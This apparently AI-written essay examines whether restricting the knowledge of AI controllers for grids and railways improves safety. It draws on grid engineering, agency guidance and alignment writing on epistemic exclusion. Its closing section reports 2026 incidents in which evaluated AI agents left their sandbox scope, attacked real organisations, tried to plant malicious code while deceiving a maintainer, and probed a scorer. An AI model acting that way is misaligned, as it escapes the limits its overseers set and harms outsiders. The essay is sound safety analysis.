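# Restricting the domain knowledge of AI controllers for critical infrastructure

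## How grids and railways are controlled, and where AI enters

Power grids and railways are critical infrastructure, meaning physical systems whose failure endangers people and stops much other activity. Automatic equipment and human operators run them together, and operators have begun to hand parts of the work to artificial intelligence (AI). One proposal for keeping such AI safe is to limit its knowledge. An AI system that runs a power grid would have knowledge of the grid's layout, the limits of its equipment and the usual patterns of demand, but would lack general knowledge, such as how to attack software or persuade people, that it could use to do harm outside its task. A restricted controller is an AI controller that its builders have deliberately limited in this way. The amount of knowledge it needs varies a lot with the part of the control system it takes over.

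### The layers of grid control

A grid stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Each line and transformer can also carry only so much power without overheating. Several layers of control keep frequency and flows within bounds, and they are easiest to tell apart by speed.

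Protection relays are the fastest grid controls. A relay measures current and voltage at one piece of equipment, and when the readings indicate a fault, such as a short circuit, it triggers a breaker that disconnects the equipment. Detection takes milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in. Most relays work from local measurements and a few settings that an engineer chose beforehand.

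Automatic frequency control works over seconds. Participating power plants raise their output when the frequency falls, and a central controller then sends adjusted targets to selected plants every few seconds until the frequency returns to its nominal value.

Dispatch works over minutes to hours. It determines which plants run, at what output, and which reserves to call on when the forecast is wrong. The slowest reserve product that European operators exchange on a shared platform has an activation time of 30 minutes, according to Swissgrid (2022), the transmission system operator (TSO) that runs the Swiss high-voltage grid. Human operators in the TSO's control room oversee all of this. They plan the next day, approve maintenance outages and deal with whatever the automation does not cover.

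Slower layers of control need more information. A relay can work with information about one line, while dispatch has to account for the whole network, the weather, the market and the maintenance schedule. So if there is any case for putting a broadly trained AI model in charge of something on the grid, it will be in the slow layers, where there is time to reason and many factors to consider.

Railways have a similar split between a fast protective layer and a slow planning one. The protective layer is the interlocking, the logic that ties signals to points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another). A signal clears for a route only if every set of points along it is in position and locked, the track is free, and no conflicting route is already set. If a dispatcher requests a conflicting route, the request fails. Dispatching is the planning layer. When a train runs late,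 the dispatcher decides which trains wait, which go first and which take another track. As long as the interlocking works, a bad dispatching decision delays trains but should not cause a collision.

### Relieving an overloaded line

Take a controller whose job is to relieve overloaded transmission lines. Electricity does not follow a path that anyone picks for it. It spreads over all available paths according to their electrical properties, and engineers often approximate the result with a linear formula:

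$$f_\ell = \sum_i H_{\ell i}\, p_i, \qquad |f_\ell| \le F_\ell$$

Here $p_i$ is the net power that enters the network at point $i$, $H_{\ell i}$ is the share of that power that crosses line $\ell$ on its way to a fixed reference point, and $F_\ell$ is the line's limit. The controller can act in two ways. It can change the output of generators, which changes $p$, or switch equipment in a substation, which changes the layout of the network and therefore $H$.

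The limits must hold both for the network as it stands and after the loss of any single element, a rule engineers call N-1. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 240 megawatts from a windy region to a city. Each line carries 80, which is within its limit. If one line fails, the other two carry 120 each and overheat, protection disconnects them, and the city loses power. To satisfy N-1 beforehand, the controller can lower generation in the windy region by 40 megawatts and raise it by the same amount near the city, so that losing one line leaves 100 on each remaining line, but the TSO has to pay generators for the change.

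Switching costs almost nothing but is much harder to get right. Lines enter a substation on heavy conductors called busbars, and opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation into two separate points, which shifts power onto other routes. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe how the Dutch transmission system operator TenneT searches for such splits in part of its 110-kilovolt grid. The area has only nine controllable substations, and the designers allow at most three open couplers at once. Even with these limits, if each split substation had ten possible configurations (an invented but plausible figure), there would be about 88,000 layouts to check for every time step of the day.

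TenneT's tool uses the operational grid model and forecasts of generation and demand. Besides capping the number of open couplers, its designers require at least two lines or transformers on each busbar and discard any layout in which a single failure would cut off part of the network. The tool runs the evening before, so an hour of computing is acceptable. A real-time controller has less time to compute. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) studies such a controller on a simulated grid. The controller combines switching with curtailment and changes to generator output, and it must correct an overload before the disturbance spreads.

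Every input concerns the grid. Using these inputs requires no knowledge of software exploits, human psychology or even language, so the overloaded line is a natural test case for a restricted controller.

### Where the 2025 guidance places AI

Industrial engineers use the Purdue Model to sort the equipment of a plant or network into levels, from the physical process up to the company's office computers. Levels 0 to 3 are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Levels 4 and 5 are business systems.

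In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which maps AI to these levels. The table summarizes that mapping.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
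|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of training data |
| 1, local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Monitoring and control systems, operator screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Data archives, operations management | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
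| 4 and 5, business networks | Company IT | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

A national grid spans thousands of sites, so the levels fit it only loosely, but the controller for overloaded lines belongs somewhere around levels 2 and 3. The agencies write that predictive machine learning typically sits at levels 0 to 3 and large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. This describes current practice and does not rule out other placements.

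The agencies are much firmer about safety. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They define safety as physical safety, the prevention of harm to people and property, so the statement applies more clearly to the work of relays and interlockings than to choosing between two generators on cost. A decision about an overloaded line could count as a safety decision or not, depending on how close the network is to a cascading failure.

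Their reason is reliability. Language models hallucinate, producing plausible false statements that an operator or a machine might act on. Restricted controllers are meant to address a different worry. A language model that never hallucinated would meet the reliability concern even if it kept all its knowledge of hacking, and a controller that knew only its own grid could still be wrong too often. The guidance therefore supports keeping general models away from safety functions, but it only weakly supports restricting knowledge as such.

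The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by any AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may be too slow to meet OT timing requirements. They want a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. They prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, so the AI has no standing connection into the network. These recommendations apply equally to small forecasting models and chatbots.

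### Forecasting, advising and acting

A system's Purdue level describes where its software runs, but how its output is used is probably more important. A forecasting system estimates a quantity, such as tomorrow's demand. An advising system proposes an action that a person accepts or rejects. An acting system sends commands that take effect without a person approving each one. The same algorithm can move from advising to acting without learning anything new if someone connects its output to the equipment.

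AI is now routine in forecasting and similar predictive work. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that US utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven or unauditable output limits wider use. One expert thought most utilities could not reconstruct afterwards what an AI system had read and done. In China, the operator of a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River launched a large AI model in July 2026. A company official told Xinhua (*China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation*, 2026) that the model cuts the time needed to analyse river inflow and plan from it from one or two hours to about ten minutes, and makes forecasts around 5 percent more accurate.

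The use of AI to advise operators is newer. TenneT's GridOptions tool is the best-documented case. It narrows the possible switching plans for the next day to some 20 or 30, shows the operator how they trade off line loading against the amount of switching, and leaves the choice to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a TSO's control room. However, the first version consists of fast load-flow calculations, filtering rules and a shortest-path search. None of these is a trained model, so the question of whether the tool has knowledge beyond the grid hardly arises.

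Other TSOs are following. NESO, the British system operator, treats this kind of tool in *Network Topology Optimisation* as decision support that will become part of daily work. It counted 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States with tools "partially developed and operational", which leaves unclear how many are in daily use, and judged the technology to be at an early stage. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from TU Delft, reports that the first tools in control rooms still only assist operators. *Transmission Topology Optimization*, from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), describes a similar US design, in which software takes in the existing estimate of the grid's state and gives operators a list of switching options. Automatic action on the grid is much older than AI, and INL notes that special protection schemes already carry out corrective switching automatically.

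There is less evidence on railways. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for the Swiss Federal Railways, mention two systems, both used for dispatching. The Swiss company's Rail Control System monitors traffic and offers routing options, and Deutsche Bahn in Germany has an automatic dispatching assistant. Rail traffic management still relies on classical optimisation, and the more ambitious learning methods run in simulators. The paper mentions no AI in interlocking, as one would expect, but it presents a framework and is not a full survey of systems in use.

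The clearest case of AI that acts rather than advises is in Switzerland. Swissgrid has to buy control energy, which is short-notice power that corrects imbalances, and its Optimizer began as a tool that advised operators on which offers to take. Operators barely used it, partly because it took too much time, and the company once brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the team put an automated version into production (Swissgrid, 2026). It forecasts the imbalance, picks the cheapest suitable offers and activates them, while operators check the results regularly. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the system first draws on a reserve that operators used to activate by hand and keeps the automatic reserve for critical situations.

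Two features of this case seem important. First, the system moved from advising to acting because the human step was the bottleneck, and control rooms elsewhere are busy too. Second, its job is narrow. As Swissgrid describes it, the system chooses among market offers, and the company does not mention it switching lines or using a language model. If it chooses badly, the faster layers of frequency control can still absorb part of the error.

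### Does a general model issue commands anywhere?

A general model, such as a large language model, is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed US government reports and other literature on the energy, water and financial sectors and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). Part of the reason was that operators feared errors in critical systems.

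*国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (科技日报, 2026) describes a large model that had by then worked for a year in the dispatch centre of Shenzhen's grid. The model filters alarms, cutting the signals that a distribution dispatcher has to monitor from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. It checks operation tickets, which are written switching instructions, in ten-odd seconds, a review that used to take a dispatcher half an hour. In 2026 it also became part of the "self-healing" process that restores power after a fault, which now takes 1.5 minutes on average for successful restorations on 10-kilovolt equipment. When the model forecasts an overload, the grid calls on a pool of car chargers, air conditioners and batteries.

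A dispatcher quoted in 科技日报 calls the model an assistant, but 1.5 minutes leaves a person little time to weigh a proposal. The article does not make clear whether the model, older automation or a human sends the switching command. It also does not specify what the model was trained on, so the model may or may not count as general. Even the alarm filter does more than advise, because dispatchers never see the warnings it hides and so cannot overrule it.

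The label "large model" or "foundation model" does not by itself show how broad a system's knowledge is or whether it is used for real-time control. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes grid foundation models that a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States trained on voltages, power and frequency instead of text. Such a model may be large and still contain knowledge only of electricity. China Southern Power Grid (2026), the parent company of the Shenzhen utility, advertises a foundation model for the power sector, but the application it demonstrated in July 2026 writes planning reports for distribution networks, a task very different from real-time control.

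Elsewhere, work with general models consists mostly of proposals, tests and prototypes. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a project in which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services evaluate tools that combine generative AI with explicit knowledge of physics. The trials take place in the laboratory's own operations centre, and the tools are meant to help operators make decisions. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, present a system in which a language model runs a simulated copy of the grid, also to support decisions in a control room. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, write that engineers "increasingly" propose AI agents for critical systems.

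None of the operators named here reports that a general model sends commands to the grid or the railway on its own authority, though a fuller account of the Shenzhen case could change that. Chinese policy goes further. The NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) direct the industry to explore AI models in both "auxiliary decision-making" and the "dispatch control" of power grids. People in the industry interviewed by 经济参考报 for *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) sound more cautious. They expect AI to assist and humans to decide for a good while yet, with professionals keeping the key dispatch decisions.

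## What it means to limit a controller's knowledge

A utility that lets an AI controller relieve overloaded lines can limit it by requiring an operator to approve every switching plan, connecting it to only a few substations, choosing a fairly weak algorithm, or restricting what it knows. These limits prevent different kinds of harm, and a controller can be narrow in one way and broad in another, though people tend to call all of these limits "narrow AI".

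A restricted controller's domain knowledge is the knowledge it needs to run its own physical system, and its excluded knowledge is what its builders deliberately leave out. This restriction is in addition to any limits on what the controller may do. A thermostat has no knowledge of hacking, but nobody chose that as a safeguard, so it isn't a restricted controller in any useful sense.

"Knowledge" is used loosely here, because a neural network contains no list of facts that an engineer could read. A practical test of whether a system has knowledge of a fact is whether its outputs change appropriately when the fact matters. By this test, a model that forecasts higher demand on cold evenings has some knowledge of heating, even if the word "heating" appears nowhere in its data.

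### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants discussed, describes AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at a task. Risk generally increases with each property, and systems that combine all three are the hardest to control.

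AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in one domain but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. The example closest to a grid controller is a hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. Song and colleagues consider its loss-of-control risk negligible because its generality is low, even though its autonomy and intelligence would be high. The same reasoning would apply to a line controller that acts without approval and finds better switching plans than any engineer. Low loss-of-control risk doesn't rule out other harms, since the car could still run someone over and the controller could still black out a city.

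The same scheme yields three research directions, one for each property that a designer might leave out. Minimally agentic systems lack autonomy, and intelligence-bounded systems have capped competence. A restricted controller fits the third direction, "de-generalised (domain-scoped) systems". This direction includes unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, and domain distillation, which transfers ability in one domain to another model.

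However, Song and colleagues describe the aim of domain scoping as excluding "risky knowledge and behaviours", and a system can have the knowledge without showing the behaviours. A language model with strict instructions to discuss only the grid behaves narrowly but keeps everything it learned about malware. A purpose-built controller trained only on data and simulations of its own system might hold decades of readings from every substation and still have very low generality, so the range of subjects a controller knows about matters much more here than the amount it knows.

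The second edition of the consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is limited to general-purpose AI and states that narrow systems such as self-driving cars are out of scope. The 2025 edition had the same focus but used self-driving cars to illustrate a safer kind of design. Under the 2026 wording, the research agenda covers a language model with some of its knowledge removed but not a controller trained only on grid simulations. The new edition gives priority to filtering training data and to unlearning that survives tampering, but mainly to keep weapons-relevant and abusive content out of models that anyone can download. Anyone who wants to apply those methods to a control room will have to work out how well they transfer.

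### Accessible knowledge, intelligence and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines a system's accessible knowledge base, $\mathcal{K}_0$, as the set of relevant propositions it can access without new measurements, new experiments or expanded permissions. For the line controller, this includes the network model, the equipment limits and the daily forecasts. It also includes the public internet if the controller's server has an open web connection. If the system would first have to break into another computer to reach information, Luuk treats the gain as an increase in control.

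This boundary is a bit awkward for a controller, which takes in new measurements every few seconds. Each switching operation, such as opening a coupler between two busbars, also shows how the power flows respond. If the controller's software stores these results and learns from them, the controller can gain knowledge during ordinary operation even if its training data was restricted.

Intelligence, in Luuk's scheme, is how well a system uses the knowledge it has. The system submits a ranked list of $k$ proposals, $h_1$ to $h_k$, and an agreed test $E$ accepts or rejects each one. The score is

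$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{E(h_i)=\text{accept}\}, \qquad W=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ never increase down the list, and the term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for an accepted proposal and 0 for a rejected one. One system is more intelligent than another in a domain if its average score over many tasks is higher when both have equivalent accessible knowledge and the same computing budget.

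Suppose two controllers each propose three plans for an overload, weighted 3, 2 and 1, and each plan is tested with a load-flow calculation that checks the N-1 rule. The first controller's top and bottom plans pass, for a score of 4/6, or about 0.67. The second controller's middle plan is its only one to pass, for a score of 2/6, or about 0.33. If this gap persists over many overloads, the first controller is more intelligent, provided the comparison is fair. If the first controller also had a wind forecast that the second lacked, its higher scores may just reflect that extra knowledge.

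A system's control, or action surface, is the set of actions it can execute with its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. The line controller's action surface might consist of opening and closing couplers in nine substations and changing the output of six power plants. Autonomy is related but separate, because a controller can have a large action surface and still need an operator's approval for each command.

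Luuk then combines the three quantities into a measure of competence, meaning a system's capacity to have an impact on the world:

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C$$

The scores $I$, $K$ and $C$ measure intelligence, knowledge and control from 0 to 1 for a fixed domain, class of goals and time horizon. The term $IKC$ stands for what the system works out for itself, such as a switching plan that no engineer has tried. $KC$ stands for following known procedures, such as the control room's standard remedies for a familiar overload. $C$ by itself stands for the effect of access. For example, a controller with a faulty program and permission to open breakers can cut off a town without understanding what it is doing.

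If $K$ falls to zero, the formula's first two terms vanish and $C$ remains. For a maximally intelligent system with fixed control, competence falls from $3C$ to $C$. If control falls to zero, all three terms vanish. The factor of three comes from giving each term a weight of one, not from measurement. Luuk calls the circuit behind the formula a minimal schematic decomposition, and its assumptions don't fix those weights. Whatever the weights, restricting knowledge cannot remove the harm that comes from access alone.

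$K$ also depends on the goal. The line controller's score would be close to 1 for relieving an overload and close to 0 for breaking into a bank's computers. A restricted controller is supposed to have this profile, but some harmful goals require the same knowledge as its job.

### Claims about knowledge and claims about action

An operator who relies on a restriction will eventually have to state it in a form that somebody can check. In a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, these statements are called claims, and evidence has to support them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) and sorted the claims they found into types. One of these types corresponds to limiting knowledge and another to limiting action.

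An "actuation-limited" claim is a claim that a system can issue only certain commands. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment. TenneT's GridOptions tool, which only shows options to an operator, could probably meet that description. A controller that acts on the grid couldn't, so its operator would have to make a weaker claim, for instance that its commands reach only nine named substations. An engineer could check much of this by tracing network connections and permissions, without looking inside the model.

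A "knowledge-limited" claim is a claim that the model itself cannot access or infer information beyond its authorised or trained domain. Under the example wording, the model can neither retrieve nor deduce anything outside an approved knowledge base. Taken literally, this is too strong for any useful controller, because a line controller constantly deduces things that no database contains, such as the flows in a layout that nobody has ever used. The claim only makes sense if the "domain" is a subject, so that any fact about the grid is allowed whether the controller stored it or worked it out. The operator then has to decide where the subject ends, which is hard.

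Lee and colleagues also usefully distinguish between properties of a model and the equipment around it. They class a claim as control-based if it relies on a filter or other outside software to make the system refuse a request. A filter for questions about malware therefore limits a language model's outputs but not its knowledge. They class refusal learned in training as "intrinsic", together with limits on knowledge. This grouping is less helpful for defining a restricted controller, because a model that has learned to refuse can still contain the knowledge it refuses to give.

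### Four states of excluded knowledge

"The controller has no knowledge of malware" can describe several situations, some much safer than others. The table lists four, each with an example for a system that helps run the grid.

| State of the knowledge | Example | What would make it usable |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | A controller trained only on simulated flows and switching | Training on new material |
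| Learned but suppressed | A language model trained to refuse questions about malware | A prompt that gets around the refusal, or some retraining |
| Absent but inferable from inputs | No record of a factory's night shifts, but readings from the substation that supplies it | Better analysis of the same readings |
| Absent but retrievable through a tool | A language model with no facts about a certain relay's software, but with a web search tool | A search |

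The safest case is a system that never learned the knowledge in question, because the model then has none of it to recover. This is also the easiest case to establish for a purpose-built controller, since its builders can describe all of its training data. If a model was trained on a large part of the internet, it is difficult to be sure that its training data never covered a subject.

Unlearning gives weaker protection if it only suppresses knowledge instead of removing it, especially against someone who can alter the model. Song and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo even techniques designed to resist tampering. Their evidence comes from general-purpose models. It applies to a language model in a control room but has little bearing on a small numerical controller that never contained such knowledge.

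What a controller can infer depends on its capability as well as its data. A more capable controller can pick out the night shift from the same readings in which a less capable one misses it. Upgrading the algorithm may therefore give a utility's controller new knowledge without adding a data source, so an upgrade is a good reason to review the restriction.

Retrievable knowledge is simpler to restrict, because the utility can disconnect the tool. In Luuk's terms, the accessible knowledge base includes whatever the tool can reach with its initial permissions, even though none of it is in the model. How much a tool adds depends on the system that uses it. A language model could read a manual on attacking industrial software and perhaps apply it, but a controller that processes only voltages and flows could not. The controller's web connection would still give human attackers a way in.

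### Blackouts need no outside knowledge

In the earlier example, three lines carry 240 megawatts to a city, and the N-1 calculation shows that losing one line causes a blackout. A controller has to make this calculation to do its job, but the calculation also shows how to cause the blackout. If the controller can open lines, it can leave the flow at 240 megawatts and open one of them.

Knowledge of the protection settings makes the prediction more precise. Suppose the relays disconnect a line that carries more than 115 megawatts for over ten seconds (an invented setting). A controller that knows this can tell which switching actions will set off a cascade and which will only heat the wires for a while. It needs no knowledge of hacking, chemistry or human psychology. Its score for $K$ is about as high for the goal of blacking out the city as for the goal of keeping the lights on.

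The builders could withhold the protection settings, but I doubt this would help much. A controller could still infer roughly where the danger lies from the ordinary line limits. It would also be more likely to trip a relay by accident, because it couldn't tell how much room it had left. The restriction can't separate the excluded knowledge from the domain knowledge here because they are the same facts.

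So restricting knowledge is at best a defence against harm outside the controller's task. To prevent harm within the task, the utility needs to limit what the controller can do. It can deny the controller permission to open certain lines, or add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each command against physical limits and blocks unsafe ones. The filter would block a command to open one of the three lines at 240 megawatts, whether it came from a bug, a badly chosen objective or an intruder.

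### Load data and models of people

How to persuade people is a standard example of excluded knowledge, but a controller trained without any text may still learn something about people from load data. Household demand climbs when people wake up, often falls when they leave for work and climbs again when they come home. A controller that has to predict flows an hour ahead becomes more accurate by learning these routines. If knowing a fact means being able to use it, the controller has some knowledge of when people are at home.

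How much detail a controller has about people's habits depends on its measurements. A line controller can work with totals for each substation, which might combine thousands of homes. Those totals reveal the habits of a district, including its holidays, but not whether one family is away. Readings from individual meters would reveal much more, and might be useful to a controller that manages a pool of car chargers and air conditioners, like the one the Shenzhen grid calls on.

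A controller's knowledge also depends on the actions it can take. If it can change prices or turn down appliances, it can learn by trial which signals make people use less power. This is crude knowledge of how to influence people, and the controller could acquire it without any text. A line controller that only adjusts power plants and couplers has no comparable way to experiment on households.

The idea of an AI that understands machines but not minds is at least a decade old. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that models minds only in as much detail as an approved class of models allows. ("Genie" is a term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user.) This restriction is intended to make the AI less able to manipulate its programmers and to keep it from simulating people in such detail that the simulations become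 sentient. The AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists, who described what people do without discussing their mental lives. This standard permits the load forecast, because a formula that turns the hour, the temperature and the day of the week into megawatts predicts behaviour without representing anyone's beliefs or wishes. A rule against any knowledge of people would forbid that formula and most other demand forecasting. The genie's standard is therefore more sensible for a grid, provided the builders can say which models of people they approve.

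Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, generalises the idea to any subject. An epistemic exclusion is a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allows it only a restricted class of models, at some loss of accuracy. Yudkowsky noted that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that would remain stable in an AI able to reflect on its own design. The more basic obstacle he saw is that most facts are connected to many others.

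His example is an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. Since the basement affects other things, training for accuracy might lead the AI to build something that functions as a model of the basement, even if it isn't officially one. A demand forecaster could do this with households. Even if its builders removed every column labelled "occupancy", the network could still form an internal quantity that rises and falls with the number of people at home, because this quantity helps predict load.

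Yudkowsky's other example is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is a prime number. This seems hard to prevent if the mathematician can multiply 3 by 111. The N-1 calculation poses the same problem. If a utility forbids its controller to hold a list of the line failures that would do the most damage, the controller can still recreate the list from the network model and the line limits, and it has to do so to satisfy N-1.

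*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a different exclusion, in which the system's model of the world has no special entry for the system itself or for the consequences of its outputs. A tool that only forecasts demand could perhaps work this way, but a controller can't, because choosing a switching plan requires predicting how its own actions will change the flows.

These examples show that perfect exclusion is unrealistic when the excluded facts are tied to the job, but imperfect exclusion may still be useful. Yudkowsky pointed out that a practical exclusion may not require the controller to predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded subject. A utility that wants to protect households may be satisfied if no one can recover an individual family's routine from the controller. Substation totals might be enough for that, even though they contain plenty of information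 about people in general. Software exploits are easier to exclude because they have little connection to the flow of power through a network.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the behaviorist genie in a comment on the Arbital entry. He thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could control only until it started thinking about people, and argued that such a system would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble in another way. His point about usefulness is much weaker for a line controller, which doesn't need to understand minds. His second point still partly applies. If a utility believes that its controller would attack other systems as soon as it learned how, it should not connect that controller to the grid. A restriction is easier to justify as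 protection against faults that the utility doesn't know about.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* raises the concern that an AI far more capable than an infrastructure controller might notice a block in its own thinking, suspect that a hostile party had planted it, and remove it. The post offers only what it describes as a single imagined scenario. A controller that can't inspect or rewrite its own software has no obvious way to do the same.

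Yudkowsky later returned to the subject in fiction, and *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the relevant passage, a list of principles for building a limited AI. One principle, "domaining", is very close to the definition of a restricted controller. The AI should figure out only what it needs to know to understand its task, and it should ideally keep separate subjects apart, on the grounds that many threats come from reasoning across domains. Another, "whitelisting", is to draw every boundary by listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. This is practical for load data, because a builder can specify that the controller receives substation totals, temperature and the calendar. To forbid "human behaviour" instead, the builder would have to find every signal that carries traces of it, which on a power grid is nearly all of them.

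## The argument for restricting knowledge, premise by premise

A utility that restricts what its controller knows gives up some ability in exchange for safety. Whether that is a good trade depends on an argument with four premises:

1. A controller of powerful equipment could do grave harm, beyond what an ordinary malfunction would do.
2. Much of that harm requires knowledge that the controller's task does not.
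3. Builders can separate the two kinds of knowledge.
4. Restricting knowledge adds safety that limits on action alone do not provide.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If builders can't separate the two kinds of knowledge, they can't make a restricted controller, and if limits on action already provide all the achievable safety, there is no reason to make one. The first premise is fairly easy to accept. The argument is most likely to fail at the fourth.

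### Harm beyond ordinary malfunction

The first premise has to be that an AI controller could do worse harm than the faults and bad software that already cause blackouts. Unlike a fault, which has no aim, a controller whose objective has gone wrong, or which an intruder has taken over, can keep selecting the actions that do the most damage.

The N-1 rule illustrates the difference. With their combined load cut to 200 megawatts, the three lines into the city satisfy N-1. If two fail at once, the third carries all 200, twice its limit, and trips. If random faults put each line out of service independently for one hour in a thousand (an invented figure), two lines are out together for about three hours in a million, or roughly a minute and a half a year. Real faults cluster, since one storm can bring down several lines, but the rule still relies on double failures being rare. A controller permitted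 to open all three lines can cause a double failure whenever its program selects one.

Luuk argues that the immediate danger from a system depends on how much control it has over critical infrastructure, regardless of its intelligence. Luuk compares such a system to rulers of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state and do enormous harm with little understanding of economics or public health, because the state carries out their orders.

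Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, an opinion piece on the North American rules for grid security, argues that language models may advise the people who run the grid but should not operate or monitor it themselves. Its example is an AI agent that is allowed to disconnect a line in an emergency. According to the piece, the model is too complex for anyone to read, so nobody could be certain that the agent would never invent an emergency, and no supplier could be sure that a fix had worked. The piece requires 100 percent certainty, a standard that no relay or human operator meets. Its argument also depends on whether engineers can inspect a model, and a neural network trained only on power flows might be just as hard to read.

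Engineers already design grids and railways on the assumption that parts of the control system will fail. This is a good objection to the premise for railways, because the interlocking blocks conflicting routes no matter who requests them. The objection is weaker for the grid, where a relay can work as designed by disconnecting a line to save it, and the city may still lose power. None of the sources named here documents a case in which an AI controller did this kind of damage, so the premise rests on reasoning about what the equipment allows.

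### Harm that needs outside knowledge

A controller can cause a blackout with knowledge of the grid alone, so the second premise has to be about other harm, such as attacking systems outside the controller's network, deceiving the operators, or interfering with attempts to switch the controller off. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) did some of these things to real targets without anyone asking them to.

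The best-documented case comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks, over 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 left its scope in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

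Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they were far from independent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it thought harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that this disclosure came days after Anthropic and OpenAI admitted to incidents with their own models. Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of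 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined that attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Out-Law also reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but that is rather unlikely for a government institute with no model to sell.

All of these agents were taking hacking tests, which complicates their use as evidence. Their task required knowledge of how to attack software, so restricted versions of them would have kept it. The knowledge that the agent in the British case used beyond its task was mainly about people and how to mislead them. A controller that relieves overloaded lines needs neither kind of knowledge, so the premise fits the controller better than it fits the agents in the tests.

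We can learn almost nothing about control rooms from the rate of one in five. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI can't yet determine when the agent understood that its actions were real. The incidents involved no physical equipment. There was also no comparison with an agent that lacked the relevant knowledge, so we can't tell whether a restriction would have prevented any of them.

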